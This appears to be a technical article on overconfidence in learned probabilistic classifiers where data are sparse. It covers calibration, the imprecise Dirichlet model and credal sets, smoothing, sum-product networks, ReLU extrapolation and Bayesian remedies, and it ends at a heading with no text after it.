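# Overconfidence of learned probabilistic models where training data are sparse, and imprecise probabilities as a remedy

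## Probability, ignorance and sets of probabilities

In machine learning, a probabilistic model uses past examples to assign a probability to each possible outcome for a new input. The model is overconfident when it gives its predictions higher probabilities than the rate at which they are correct. This tends to happen in parts of the input space with few or no training examples. One proposed remedy is to replace the single probability with a set of probabilities that is wide where there are few examples.

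Suppose a hospital estimates a patient's chance of recovery from earlier patients with the same recorded features. For one new patient, there are 10 earlier patients, of whom 8 recovered. For another, there are 1,000, of whom 800 recovered. The estimate is 0.8 for both, so a doctor who sees only that figure cannot tell which one is based on more data. But the smaller sample is compatible with a wider range of recovery rates. If the true rate were 0.6, a group of 10 would have at least 8 recoveries about one time in six, while a group of 1,000 would almost never have 800 or more.

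The logician C. S. Peirce, in *The Probability of Induction* (1878), held that describing a state of belief takes two numbers, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it. Philosophers now distinguish the balance of evidence, which is the way it points, from its weight, which is how much of it there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the difference with two coins. A hundred tosses of one coin have come up heads about half the time, while nobody has tossed the other and its bias is unknown. Both coins get 0.5 if belief in heads is represented by a single probability, but with sets of probabilities the first gets {0.5} and the second gets the whole interval from 0 to 1.

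Defenders of single probabilities reply that a probability based on a lot of evidence changes little when new evidence arrives, a property the encyclopedia discusses as resiliency. One more death among the matching patients would lower 8/10 to 8/11, or 0.73, but would lower 800/1,000 only to 0.799. So an ordinary probability model can represent how much evidence supports an estimate by how much that estimate would change with further data. That seems right, but it does not help the doctor who receives only the 0.8. The user needs a second number, and the practical dispute is over which one to report.

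### Classifiers, calibration and two sorts of uncertainty

A classifier uses an input's features to assign it to one of a finite number of classes. A probabilistic classifier gives each class a probability and usually predicts the most probable class. It is a precise model if it outputs a single probability distribution for each input. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, distinguish discriminative classifiers, which directly estimate the probability of each class given the features, from generative classifiers, which estimate the joint probability of class and features, p(c, f), and then divide by the total probability of the features, p(f).

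That division discards useful information about how rare the input is. If the joint probabilities of two classes are 0.08 and 0.02, the first class gets a probability of 0.8. If they are 0.00008 and 0.00002, it still gets 0.8, although the second input is a thousand times rarer by the model's estimate.

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the predictions to which it gives probability 0.7 should be correct. A model is overconfident when its predictions are correct less often than its probabilities imply, and it takes many predictions to establish this. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs that an image classifier got wrong, one with 83% certainty and the other with 88%. These two errors alone do not show that the classifier is overconfident, because even a perfectly calibrated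 model would be wrong about one time in six when it is 83% certain.

A middling probability can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about the outcome that remains even when the true probabilities are known, as with the toss of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what the true probabilities are. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. The guesser may be as unsure as before a coin toss, but a dictionary would remove the uncertainty. They also borrow an example from weather forecasting, in which one forecaster is very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, while another's best estimate is 20%, based on hardly any data.

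The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the data set records. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that patients who look identical on eight features may fall into clearly separate groups once a ninth is available, and uncertainty that looked aleatoric then disappears. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) lists three sources of epistemic uncertainty: wrong assumptions built into the model, a training set that is too small or unrepresentative, and distribution shift, where the cases met in use come from a different population than the training cases. Sparse data belong to the second source, and a remedy for them need not address the other two.

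### Average calibration and local calibration

The usual test of calibration sorts predictions into bins by their confidence, which is the probability of the predicted class, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error is the average size of the gap. Because the bins ignore where in the input space a prediction lies, errors in different places can cancel. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that assigns confidence 0.7 to every input. Half of the inputs lie in a sparse region, where the model is right 50% of the time, and half in a dense region, where it is right 90% of the time. Its expected calibration error is 0, although its confidence is 0.2 too high in the sparse region and 0.2 too low in the dense one.

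When few inputs fall in the sparse region, slight underconfidence elsewhere can cancel out large overconfidence there. Suppose a model always gives confidence 0.95, and 1% of inputs fall in a region where it is right only 60% of the time. If it is right 95.35% of the time on the other 99%, its overall accuracy is 95%. The model looks perfectly calibrated because underconfidence of 0.35 percentage points on common inputs offsets overconfidence of 35 points on rare ones.

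Xiong and colleagues looked for this pattern in 504 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured how isolated each image was by its average distance to its ten nearest neighbours, using the network's internal features. They then drew samples from the most and least isolated fifths of the images, matched so that average confidence was about the same, and compared accuracy. Accuracy differed significantly between the two groups in more than 80% of the networks, and in 72% after correcting for the number of tests. Most networks were less accurate on the isolated images. Temperature scaling, a common fix that rescales a network's outputs with one number for all inputs, barely changed the gap.

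Lower accuracy at equal confidence means that a network is more overconfident, or less underconfident, on isolated images than on crowded ones, so it could be underconfident on both. The one network that Xiong and colleagues plot in detail, though, is overconfident on the most isolated tenth of images and underconfident on the least isolated tenth, so the errors do cancel.

Such hidden errors can have causes other than sparse data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, searched for regions of over- and underconfidence in 12 language models on four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 model-benchmark pairs, the calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and these regions held on average 41% of the test examples. Because these regions are so large, a measure that detects only scarcity may well miss the errors in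 them.

Ideally, one would know a model's calibration error at a single input. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) defines this error as |a(x) − c(x)|, where c(x) is the model's confidence at input x and a(x) is the true probability that its prediction there is correct. But a(x) cannot be estimated from one labelled example, because the prediction is either right or wrong. Researchers therefore settle for local calibration, which pools nearby examples. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (Barbera, Perini and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as locally calibrated if its probabilities at each input stay close to the class frequencies among neighbouring examples, with nearer neighbours weighted more heavily.

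Pooling requires data near the input. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove an upper bound on the variance of such a local estimate, and the bound shrinks in proportion to the amount of data around the input. The check on a model is thus noisiest where the model has the least data to learn from. This is a good reason to value experiments on artificial data, where the experimenter chooses the true probabilities and therefore knows them.

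### Credal sets and the imprecise Dirichlet interval

A credal set is a set of probability distributions used in place of a single distribution. It is usually closed and convex, so it includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member assigns to it, the upper probability is the largest, and the width is the difference between them. With two classes, such as recovery and death, one interval specifies the whole set. If the probability of recovery lies between 0.6 and 0.9, the probability of death lies between 0.1 and 0.4.

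Where would such an interval come from? The simplest recipe starts from counts. The statistician Peter Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), introduced what is now known as the imprecise Dirichlet model. It builds on a standard Bayesian method. A Dirichlet prior is a probability distribution over the unknown class probabilities, and it has the same effect on the estimate as s imaginary observations shared out among the classes. If a class gets a fraction t of them, and n of the N real cases belong to that class, its estimated probability is

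(n + s·t) / (N + s).

An ordinary Bayesian has to pick a value of t, whereas Walley's model fixes only s and keeps every t between 0 and 1. The lowest estimate comes from giving the class none of the imaginary cases and the highest from giving it all of them, so the probability lies between n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s). The width of this interval is s/(N + s). With s = 2, the interval runs from 8/12 to 10/12 for the first patient and from 800/1,002 to 802/1,002 for the second.

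| Matching cases | Recovered | Interval with s = 2 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | [0, 1] | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | [0.667, 0.833] | 0.167 |
| 10 | 10 | [0.833, 1] | 0.167 |
| 1,000 | 800 | [0.798, 0.800] | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 500 | [0.499, 0.501] | 0.002 |

The top row matters most because it shows that with no data the interval is [0, 1], whereas a precise model must still produce a single number. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) illustrates the same point with a precise Bayesian model that has two classes and a symmetric prior. That model gives each class a probability of one half for the next observation, both before seeing any data and after seeing 100 cases of each class.

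A second advantage, which mattered a good deal to Walley, is that the imprecise Dirichlet interval does not depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose six marbles drawn from a bag are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and we want the probability that the next one will be red. A Bayesian who adds one imaginary marble of each colour gets 2/8 if the colours are "red" and "other", but 2/9 if they are red, green and blue. The imprecise Dirichlet interval with s = 2 is [1/8, 3/8] in both cases.

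Someone has to choose the strength s, because the data do not determine it. Bernard notes that as s approaches 0, a single red marble in a single draw makes red practically certain, and that as s grows without limit, the interval stays at [0, 1] however many marbles one draws, so nothing can be learned. Between these extremes, the choice still changes the interval a user sees. For example, s = 1 would narrow the first patient's interval to [0.727, 0.818]. But the choice does not affect which of two patients has the wider interval, because the width, s/(N + s), falls as N rises for every positive s.

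A set of probabilities can also affect the prediction. In the table's second row, every member of the set gives recovery a probability above one half, so they all predict recovery. If 2 of 3 matching patients had recovered, the interval would be [0.4, 0.8], and some members would predict recovery and others death. A credal classifier, which uses a credal set instead of a single distribution, may then return both classes.

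The formula also shows that the interval's width depends only on N. Ten recoveries out of ten give the same width as eight out of ten, and 500 recoveries among 1,000 patients give the same narrow interval width as 800. The width therefore contains no aleatoric uncertainty, and it reflects only one source of epistemic uncertainty, the size of the sample. If the 1,000 earlier patients came from a different hospital with different treatments, the interval would be just as narrow and might be quite wrong.

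N is the number of cases that match the input, not the size of the data set, and it can be tiny even in a very large collection. Thirty yes-or-no features already allow about a billion combinations, nearly all of which will have no matching case, so a plain lookup would return [0, 1] almost everywhere. Real models avoid this by sharing information between inputs or by breaking the problem into many small estimates, but those estimates can also run short of data. In *Tractable inference in credal sentential decision diagrams*, Mattei, Antonucci and colleagues (2020) put credal sets inside a kind of logical circuit and note that parameters deep in the circuit may have very few relevant examples even when the training set is huge. Other methods obtain the set in other ways, such as by perturbing a fitted model or training several, and its width need not follow s/(N + s).

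A wide set of probabilities can result from conflicting evidence as well as from ignorance, so width is not, in general, a reliable guide to the amount of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two equally reliable witnesses, one of whom reports that a coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails. A set that accommodates both reports is wide, although there is more evidence than before either witness spoke.

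### How to test a measure of reliability

A reliability measure scores each prediction, and predictions more likely to be wrong should get worse scores. Width is one candidate. Another is one minus the probability of the predicted class, which requires no extra computation. If the model's probabilities were the true ones, this value would be the exact chance of error, and no other measure could rank predictions better on average. Width can do better only where the model's probabilities are wrong, and only if those errors tend to occur where data are scarce.

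The common test is the accuracy-rejection curve. One removes the predictions one at a time, from least to most reliable, and computes the accuracy of those that remain. A good measure removes the errors early, so accuracy climbs quickly. Suppose a model makes five predictions, three right and two wrong, and a measure removes them in the order wrong, right, wrong, right, right. The table compares this with a perfect order, which removes both errors first.

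| Predictions removed | Accuracy, order above | Accuracy, perfect order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| 3 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| 4 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The average in the last row is the area under the curve, which Detavernier and De Bock compute as the mean accuracy over all possible rejection rates. Even a perfect order reaches only 0.87 here, because the model's accuracy is 0.60 before any predictions are rejected. Areas are therefore comparable between measures applied to the same predictions, but a higher area for a different model may only mean that the model was more accurate before rejection.

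The area can also make a real difference look negligible. In the example, the two orders differ at a single step. *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025) reports a case with real data in which two measures have areas of 0.9978 and 0.9968. With a tenth of the predictions removed, the better measure raised accuracy by more than one percentage point and cut the remaining errors by more than half. The curves were identical at higher rejection rates, so averaging over all rates hid most of the gain. The best measure can also change with the rejection rate. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) compares several measures on 11 data sets and found that the ranking by area did not always hold at particular rates. Someone who can send 10% of cases to a human expert should look at the curve near 10%.

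Another summary, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a worse score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the five-prediction example, 5 of the 6 pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.83.

Coverage is how often a set-valued output contains the truth, which is the true label if the output is a set of classes, or the true label probabilities if it is a credal set. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish marginal coverage, an average over all inputs, from conditional coverage, which must hold at each input. As with average and local calibration, sets that contain the true label 95% of the time overall may do so far less often in a poorly sampled region. Conformal prediction, a widely used way to build sets of labels, guarantees only marginal coverage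 in its basic form. High coverage is also easy to achieve if width does not matter, since the interval [0, 1] contains every probability.

The case for credal sets as a remedy for overconfidence depends on whether their width grows where data are sparse and whether width identifies errors better than the model's own probability does. The formula for the imprecise Dirichlet interval guarantees that it widens as data become sparser, but for sets built from large models this has to be shown. Even if width does grow, it may not identify errors better. Among the hospital's patients, the group with 500 recoveries in 1,000 has an interval of width 0.002, and any prediction about these patients will be wrong about half the time. The group with 10 recoveries in 10 has an interval of width 0.167, but even at its lower end a prediction of recovery would be wrong only one time in six. Rejecting the predictions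 with the widest intervals would remove the second group first, even though its predictions are less likely to be wrong.

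## Theory of why fitted models are confident where data are sparse

A measure of data scarcity helps to find errors only if models tend to be too confident where data are scarce. The common ways of building a classifier favour extreme probabilities, although the noise in estimates from few cases could in principle make a model too cautious as often as too confident. Models based on counts reach these extremes by multiplying many noisy estimates together, and neural networks by extending trends far beyond their training data.

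### Small counts and smoothing

A naive Bayes classifier treats the features as independent within each class. It counts how often each feature value occurs among a class's training cases, turns the counts into probabilities and multiplies them. If a value never occurs in a class, its estimated probability there is 0, and so is the product, whatever the other features indicate. *Confidence Interval of Probability Estimator of Laplace Smoothing* (2017) describes this zero-frequency problem for documents, where a word missing from a class's training examples should get a small nonzero probability.

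The usual fix is smoothing, which adds a constant α to every count. *Naive Bayes and Text Classification I* (2014) uses the standard names Laplace smoothing for α = 1 and Lidstone smoothing for α < 1.

Suppose classes A and B have 20 training cases each, and a yes-or-no feature has the value "yes" once in A and never in B. Smoothing adds α to each count, so the probabilities of "yes" are (1 + α)/(20 + 2α) in A and α/(20 + 2α) in B. The denominators cancel, so a "yes" in a new case multiplies the odds in favour of A by (1 + α)/α. The table shows the result for one such feature and for three, starting from even odds.

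| Smoothing α | Odds, one feature | Odds, three features | Probability of A, three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 0.889 |
| 0.5 | 3 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 0.964 |
| 0.1 | 11 to 1 | 1,331 to 1 | 0.9992 |
| 0.01 | 101 to 1 | 1,030,301 to 1 | 0.999999 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 1 |

The data are the same in every row, so the differences in confidence come entirely from α. The data are also weak evidence, because if "yes" were equally common in both classes, a single "yes" would fall in A half the time, and three features would all show this pattern one time in eight. With larger counts, the choice of α hardly matters. For example, a value seen 100 times among 1,000 cases of A and 50 times among 1,000 of B gives odds of 1.98 to 1 with α = 1 and 2.00 to 1 with α = 0.1.

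The right value of α depends on how the true frequencies are distributed. Laplace smoothing is equivalent to a Bayesian prior that makes every possible frequency equally likely. In the notation of the imprecise Dirichlet model, smoothing a yes-or-no feature by α adds s = 2α imaginary cases, split equally between the two values. A small α therefore amounts to assuming that most frequencies are close to 0 or 1. If that assumption is true, one "yes" in A is strong evidence, and odds of 11 to 1 are correct. A modeller can tune α on held-out cases, but this normally gives one compromise value for all features, and there are too few cases of a particular rare value to tell whether the compromise suits it. A credal classifier would keep a range of priors instead of choosing one.

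Zero counts can also reverse a prediction. Cattaneo (2010), in *Naive classifiers and zero counts*, gives an example with 50 objects in class a and 50 in class b. In class a, one object is red and one is big. In class b, one is red and all 50 are big. For a new object that is both red and big, the probability of class a computed from the raw proportions is 0.02. If the one red object in class b had been blue, that probability would be 1.

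With uniform priors (α = 1), the same change moves the probability only from 0.038 to 0.073. But α = 0.01 would give 0.67 after the change, and the predicted class switches at α = 1/48. Cattaneo also computes a maximum-likelihood estimate that counts the new object as data, although its class is unknown, and gets 0.021. Methods that seem reasonable can therefore give 0.021, 0.073 or 1 from the same counts. *Naive Bayesian Classifiers with Extreme Probability Features* (2018) argues that the usual ways of avoiding zeros also have counterintuitive effects, and proposes a different theory of conditional probability for extreme cases.

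Text classifiers are useful for testing the theory because they have thousands of rare features. Kołcz and Chowdhury (2005), in *Improved Naive Bayes for Extremely Skewed Misclassification Costs*, note that the ratio of two probabilities can be large even when both are tiny and poorly estimated. In three document collections, they plotted the score of each misclassified document against the training-set frequency of its most common word. Misclassified documents made up of rare words tended to have more extreme scores. This fits the theory, but the plots include only errors, so they do not show how often a confident prediction in a sparse region is wrong. Kołcz and Chowdhury also caution that document length and local class imbalance may contribute to the extreme scores.

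Their remedy uses ordinary probabilities. For each document, they calculated how many copies of it they would have to add to the opposite class to reverse the prediction. They measured how much those copies would change that class's word frequencies, and multiplied the original score by the result. This reduced confidence in predictions that a few extra documents could reverse. They then set the threshold low enough to catch every document in the target class and measured the share of other documents that the classifier still labelled correctly. This share rose from 47% to 67% on Reuters news stories, from 40% to 54% on newsgroup posts and from 50% to 60% on the TREC-AP collection.

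### Fragmented data and conditional probabilities

Naive Bayes uses all the training cases of a class for each of its estimates, but more flexible models divide the data further. One example is the sum-product network, a graph that computes joint probabilities through layers of weighted sums and products. *Cascading Sum-Product Networks using Robustness* (Conaty, Martínez del Rincon and de Campos, 2018) describes a common way to learn one from a table with a row for each case and a column for each variable. The method creates a sum node by sorting the rows into clusters, and weights each cluster by its share of the rows. It creates a product node by separating groups of columns that look independent of each other. It repeats these steps on each smaller table until only single variables remain. If it splits the rows just once, by class, and then treats all the columns as independent, the network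 is equivalent to naive Bayes.

Every split leaves fewer rows for the estimates below it. A million rows shrink to about 977 per branch after ten even two-way splits and to about 8 after seventeen. Real splits are uneven, so some branches run out of rows much sooner.

Villanueva Llerena and Mauá (2020), in *Efficient algorithms for robustness analysis of maximum a posteriori inference*, estimate the weight of each branch as

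(N_j + s_j) / (N_i + s),

where N_i is the number of training cases that reach the node, N_j is the number that continue along branch j, s_j is the number of imaginary cases for that branch, and s is their total. This is smoothing again, now at every node. At the top of the network, a million cases make s irrelevant. But if only 4 cases reach a two-way node and all take the same branch, that branch gets a weight of 0.98 with 0.1 imaginary cases per branch and 0.83 with 1. In the networks that Villanueva Llerena and Mauá study, the probability of a complete set of values is the product of the weights along its path, so one badly supported weight near the bottom distorts the whole result.

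Even in a toy problem, a parameter can have several conditions. Mattei and colleagues use images of four black or white pixels, with logical rules that allow only ten of the sixteen patterns. One parameter at the top of their circuit is the probability that both upper pixels are white, and every training image helps to estimate it. A parameter further down is the probability that the lower-left pixel is black, given that the upper two are white and the lower-right one is black, so only images that meet all three conditions help to estimate it.

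Small subsets produce overconfidence as well as noise, because their cases often all take the same branch by chance. If two branches are equally likely, 4 cases will all take the same one an eighth of the time. Among 1,000 such nodes, about 125 would have a weight near 0 or 1 when the correct value is one half. Conaty et al. and Villanueva Llerena and Mauá both give overconfidence on rarely seen configurations as a reason for their work on robustness.

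A sum-product network, like any generative classifier, finds the probability of a class by dividing the joint probability of the class and the input's features by p(f), the probability of those features. This division cancels out the rarity of the input, but it does not cancel errors in the same way, because the joint probability of each class may depend on different weights deep in the network. If those weights were estimated from only a handful of cases, the ratio between the classes also rests on those few cases.

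Reporting p(f) next to the prediction may fix the problem for small models, but it is unreliable for deep generative models, neural networks that learn the distribution of complex data such as images. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) decided against this approach in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* because other researchers had found that such models can assign high likelihoods to inputs quite unlike their training data.

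An input can have a high likelihood under a model and still be unlike typical data. In a standard normal distribution over 1,000 independent variables, nearly every draw lies about 32 units from the centre. An input at the centre would therefore be far from nearly all draws, yet its likelihood would be around e^500 times that of a typical draw.

### Linear extrapolation in neural networks

Most neural network classifiers are discriminative, so they have no p(f) to discard. They are confident in unfamiliar regions because of how they extrapolate. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that this confidence approaches certainty for one large family of networks.

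A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A network built from linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region the score of every class is a linear function of the input. The softmax function then converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

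The training data determine where the pieces lie, but only within the range of the data. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), small ReLU networks learn the curve x² from points between −3 and 3. With more points, the error inside this range falls by almost a factor of ten. The network uses about as many pieces as before, so the improvement comes mostly from placing them better. Beyond the last point, there are no data to fit with another bend, and the outermost piece continues indefinitely in a straight line. If that piece matched the slope of the curve at x = 3, it would reach 51 at x = 10, where the true value is 100.

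Multiplying an input x by an ever larger number α (a scale factor here, unrelated to smoothing) moves it outward from the origin along a ray. In each region, the scores have the form Vx + a, where V has one row of slopes for each class. By the theorem, if no two classes have identical rows in any region, then for almost every x, the softmax probability of some class at αx tends to 1 as α grows without limit.

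The first step of the proof is to show that the ray eventually stays in a single region. The regions are convex, so a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it, and the ray cannot leave a region and come back. Because there are only finitely many regions, the ray can change regions only finitely many times.

From then on, each class's score is a linear function of α. One class has the steepest slope along the ray, except for a negligible set of directions in which two classes tie. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, and its probability is

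1 / (1 + Σ e^(−gap)),

where the sum runs over the other classes and each gap is the leading class's score minus theirs. As the gaps grow, the sum shrinks to 0 and the probability approaches 1.

Confidence approaches 1 quickly along the ray. With two classes, if the gap between their scores grows by 1 per unit of distance from the point where they tie, confidence is 0.73 after 1 unit, 0.88 after 2, 0.993 after 5 and 0.99995 after 10. Once the ray reaches its last region, this calculation uses no data. Temperature scaling does not help, because dividing all scores by 5 only makes the network reach the same confidence five times further out.

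Hein and colleagues checked this with networks trained on four standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). They scaled up random noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scale factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN.

### Limits of the theorem

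The condition about identical rows is mild, since ordinary training is very unlikely to give two classes exactly the same slopes. The assumption of an unbounded input space is more restrictive. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no valid image is arbitrarily far away, and the theorem does not directly apply to images. On unscaled noise, the four networks' average confidence was between 46% and 83%, which is lower than the 75% to 99% on real test images but still much too high for images that show nothing. When Hein and colleagues forced the scaled noise back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still got more than 95% confidence. Networks can therefore be highly confident on meaningless images within the valid range, but these images came from a search for high confidence, so they are weak evidence about what a user would typically meet.

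The theorem also does not cover gaps inside the data, because a poorly sampled region between two well-sampled ones does not extend to infinity. A network's confidence in such a gap depends on how training happened to join the pieces. These gaps are the more common case in practice. For example, a hospital may have treated many patients of every age but few of one age with a particular combination of symptoms.

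High confidence far from the data can also be correct. A model trained on temperatures between −20 and 20 °C to predict whether ice will melt should be more confident at 500 °C than at 5 °C. The theorem shows that a ReLU network becomes confident far from the data whether or not the trend it learned holds there.

The result also depends on the architecture. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) shows that it does not hold for networks with layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales the activity in a layer separately for each input, so the class scores stay bounded however large the input is. Batch normalisation, which rescales by statistics from the training data, does not bound them. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, generally use layer normalisation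 or a close relative, so the theorem does not apply to them. But the bound may be too loose to prevent high confidence. If it allows the scores of two classes to differ by 10, confidence can still reach 0.99995.

### Precise models that stay uncertain far from the data

A model that gives each class a single probability, rather than a set of them, can still become less confident far from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove this for radial basis function networks, in which each class's score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points. The bumps fade with distance, so every score is close to 0 far from all the training points, and each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. For example, with two classes, bumps of the form e^(−r²), where r is the distance from the training point, and weights that differ between the classes by 10 in total, both probabilities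 are within 0.01 of one half at any point more than 2.5 units from the nearest training point.

A Gaussian process classifier, which places a probability distribution directly over possible score functions, behaves similarly if its kernel fades with distance. The kernel specifies how strongly the scores at two inputs are related. Where it is close to 0 for every training case, the data have almost no influence and the model returns to its prior, usually an average score of 0, which gives a probability of one half. A linear kernel, for example, does not fade with distance, so the model extrapolates in straight lines.

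Both methods assume that distance in the input space is a good measure of how relevant training examples are to a new input, which is doubtful for raw pixels. They also assume that equal class probabilities are a suitable prediction where data are lacking. If one of the two classes is a disease that affects one person in a thousand, reverting to a probability of one half would overstate the risk by a factor of 500.

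Another approach keeps the ReLU network and adds uncertainty about its weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights and averages the predictions. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show that for two classes it is enough to treat only the last layer this way. With a Gaussian distribution over that layer's weights, the limit of the confidence far away is at most

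σ( ‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8) ),

where σ is the logistic function, μ is the vector of average weights and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is the variance of the weights in the direction where they are least uncertain. The result relies on a standard approximation to the average over weights. If the Gaussian is centred on the trained weights, the predicted class never changes, so accuracy is unaffected.

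However, the guarantee can be weak. The bound is 0.83 when ‖μ‖ equals √λ, but 0.9997 when ‖μ‖ is five times √λ. Kristiadi and colleagues note that a wider prior lowers confidence far from the training data but also near it, where the model may become underconfident.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), a second paper by the same researchers, explains the remaining overconfidence. Along a ray, the average score and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance. The standard deviation grows because uncertainty about the slope has a larger effect farther out. The ratio between the two settles at a constant, and so does the confidence. The researchers therefore add a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, so that the standard deviation eventually outgrows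 the average score.

The table applies their formula, σ(d / √(1 + πv/8)), to a score gap that equals the distance d and has variance v.

| Distance d | Ordinary network, v = 0 | Bayesian network, v = d² | With added process, v = d³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.829 | 0.623 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.540 |

The added variance is assumed, not learned by the network. In its basic form, the method centres the data on the origin and adds variance that depends on distance from it. This variance is close to 0 throughout the region that the data occupy, so it would barely reduce confidence in a gap between two clusters. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest also applying the process to the network's internal features, which lets it adapt to where the data lie.

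Rashid and colleagues instead give the network an extra class that means "none of these". They make its score a positively weighted sum of the squares of the network's internal features, because a linear score like those of the other classes might be lower than theirs far from the training data. As the features grow, the squares grow faster than the linear scores, so in a ReLU network the extra class eventually scores highest in almost every direction. Training it requires examples that belong to none of the other classes, and they used 300,000 assorted images.

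To test the method, they set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then measured what share of unfamiliar inputs it accepted. With noise 10,000 units away, an ordinary network accepted at least 99% and their method accepted none. On MNIST, a network with a plain extra class accepted none of the noise when they scaled it directly outward, but 99.9% when they moved it in a random direction. Outlier exposure trains a network to give every class equal probability on a collection of unrelated images. When trained from scratch, it accepted between 57% and 100%, depending on the data set.

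The ranking was different for real but unfamiliar pictures and other inputs within the normal pixel range. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network accepted 51% of these inputs, the method with the guarantee 6.0% and the plain extra class 5.7%. A detector that fitted a density to the network's internal features accepted 38%, although it had rejected all the far-away noise. A proof about a method's behavior at infinity therefore gives little indication of how it will handle inputs that are merely unusual, which matter most to users.

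Training directly on noise has a similar limitation. Hein and colleagues trained on equal numbers of real and noise images and penalised confidence on the noise. Average confidence on new noise fell to the minimum, which is 10% with ten classes. But on three of the four data sets, small changes to the noise images, chosen to raise confidence, brought it back to between 95% and 99%. A stronger version penalised the highest confidence near each noise image. It kept confidence on altered noise at 16% or less, with almost no change in accuracy. The benefit varied on real images from other data sets. A CIFAR-10 network shown CIFAR-100 images had an average confidence of 76% both before and after this training. The theorem still applied far from the training data. The median factor by which inputs had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 9.9 on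 CIFAR-100.

### Sparse data, wrong assumptions and changed populations

Models can be just as overconfident where data are plentiful. Bennett's *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates* presents evidence that naive Bayes probabilities approach 0 or 1 exponentially as documents get longer. Because the model assumes that words are independent, it counts every word as new evidence, although many words only repeat what others have indicated. Suppose ten features are exact copies of one another, and each favours class A by 2 to 1. The correct odds are 2 to 1, but naive Bayes multiplies the ten ratios and gets 1,024 to 1. A million more cases would correct the similar odds of 1,331 to 1 in the smoothing example, but they would not change this result, because the error comes from the independence assumption rather than from sparse data.

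More data also fail to help if they come from the wrong population. Detavernier and De Bock represent this in their experiments by drawing training cases from a mixture,

P_train = (1 − γ)·P_test + γ·P_shift,

where P_test is the distribution the model will face, P_shift is some other distribution and γ sets the size of the shift. As the sample grows, a count-based model's estimates approach the frequencies in P_train, and any difference from P_test remains. Because γ and the sample size are separate settings, an experimenter can vary one and hold the other fixed.

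Outside such experiments, the causes tend to occur together. An input usually ends up far from a network's training data because the population has changed. The lack of data there leaves the scores unconstrained, and the network's linear form determines which class scores highest. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* adds randomness in training as a reason why a learned distribution may differ from the true one, and this randomness can also matter most where few data constrain the fit. One way to isolate the effect of scarcity is to add labelled cases near the input, drawn from the population of interest, and retrain the same model. An error due to small samples should shrink, whereas one due to the independence assumption will generally persist.

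## Theory of how a set of probabilities can register sparse data

A set of probabilities can indicate sparse data only if its width depends on the amount of data. Researchers build such sets, called credal sets, for classifiers mainly by varying the prior, perturbing a model's learned parameters, keeping every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one, or training several models and comparing their outputs. Each method makes the set wide for a different reason, and in some versions that reason is unrelated to the amount of data.

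### Varying the prior: the naive credal classifier

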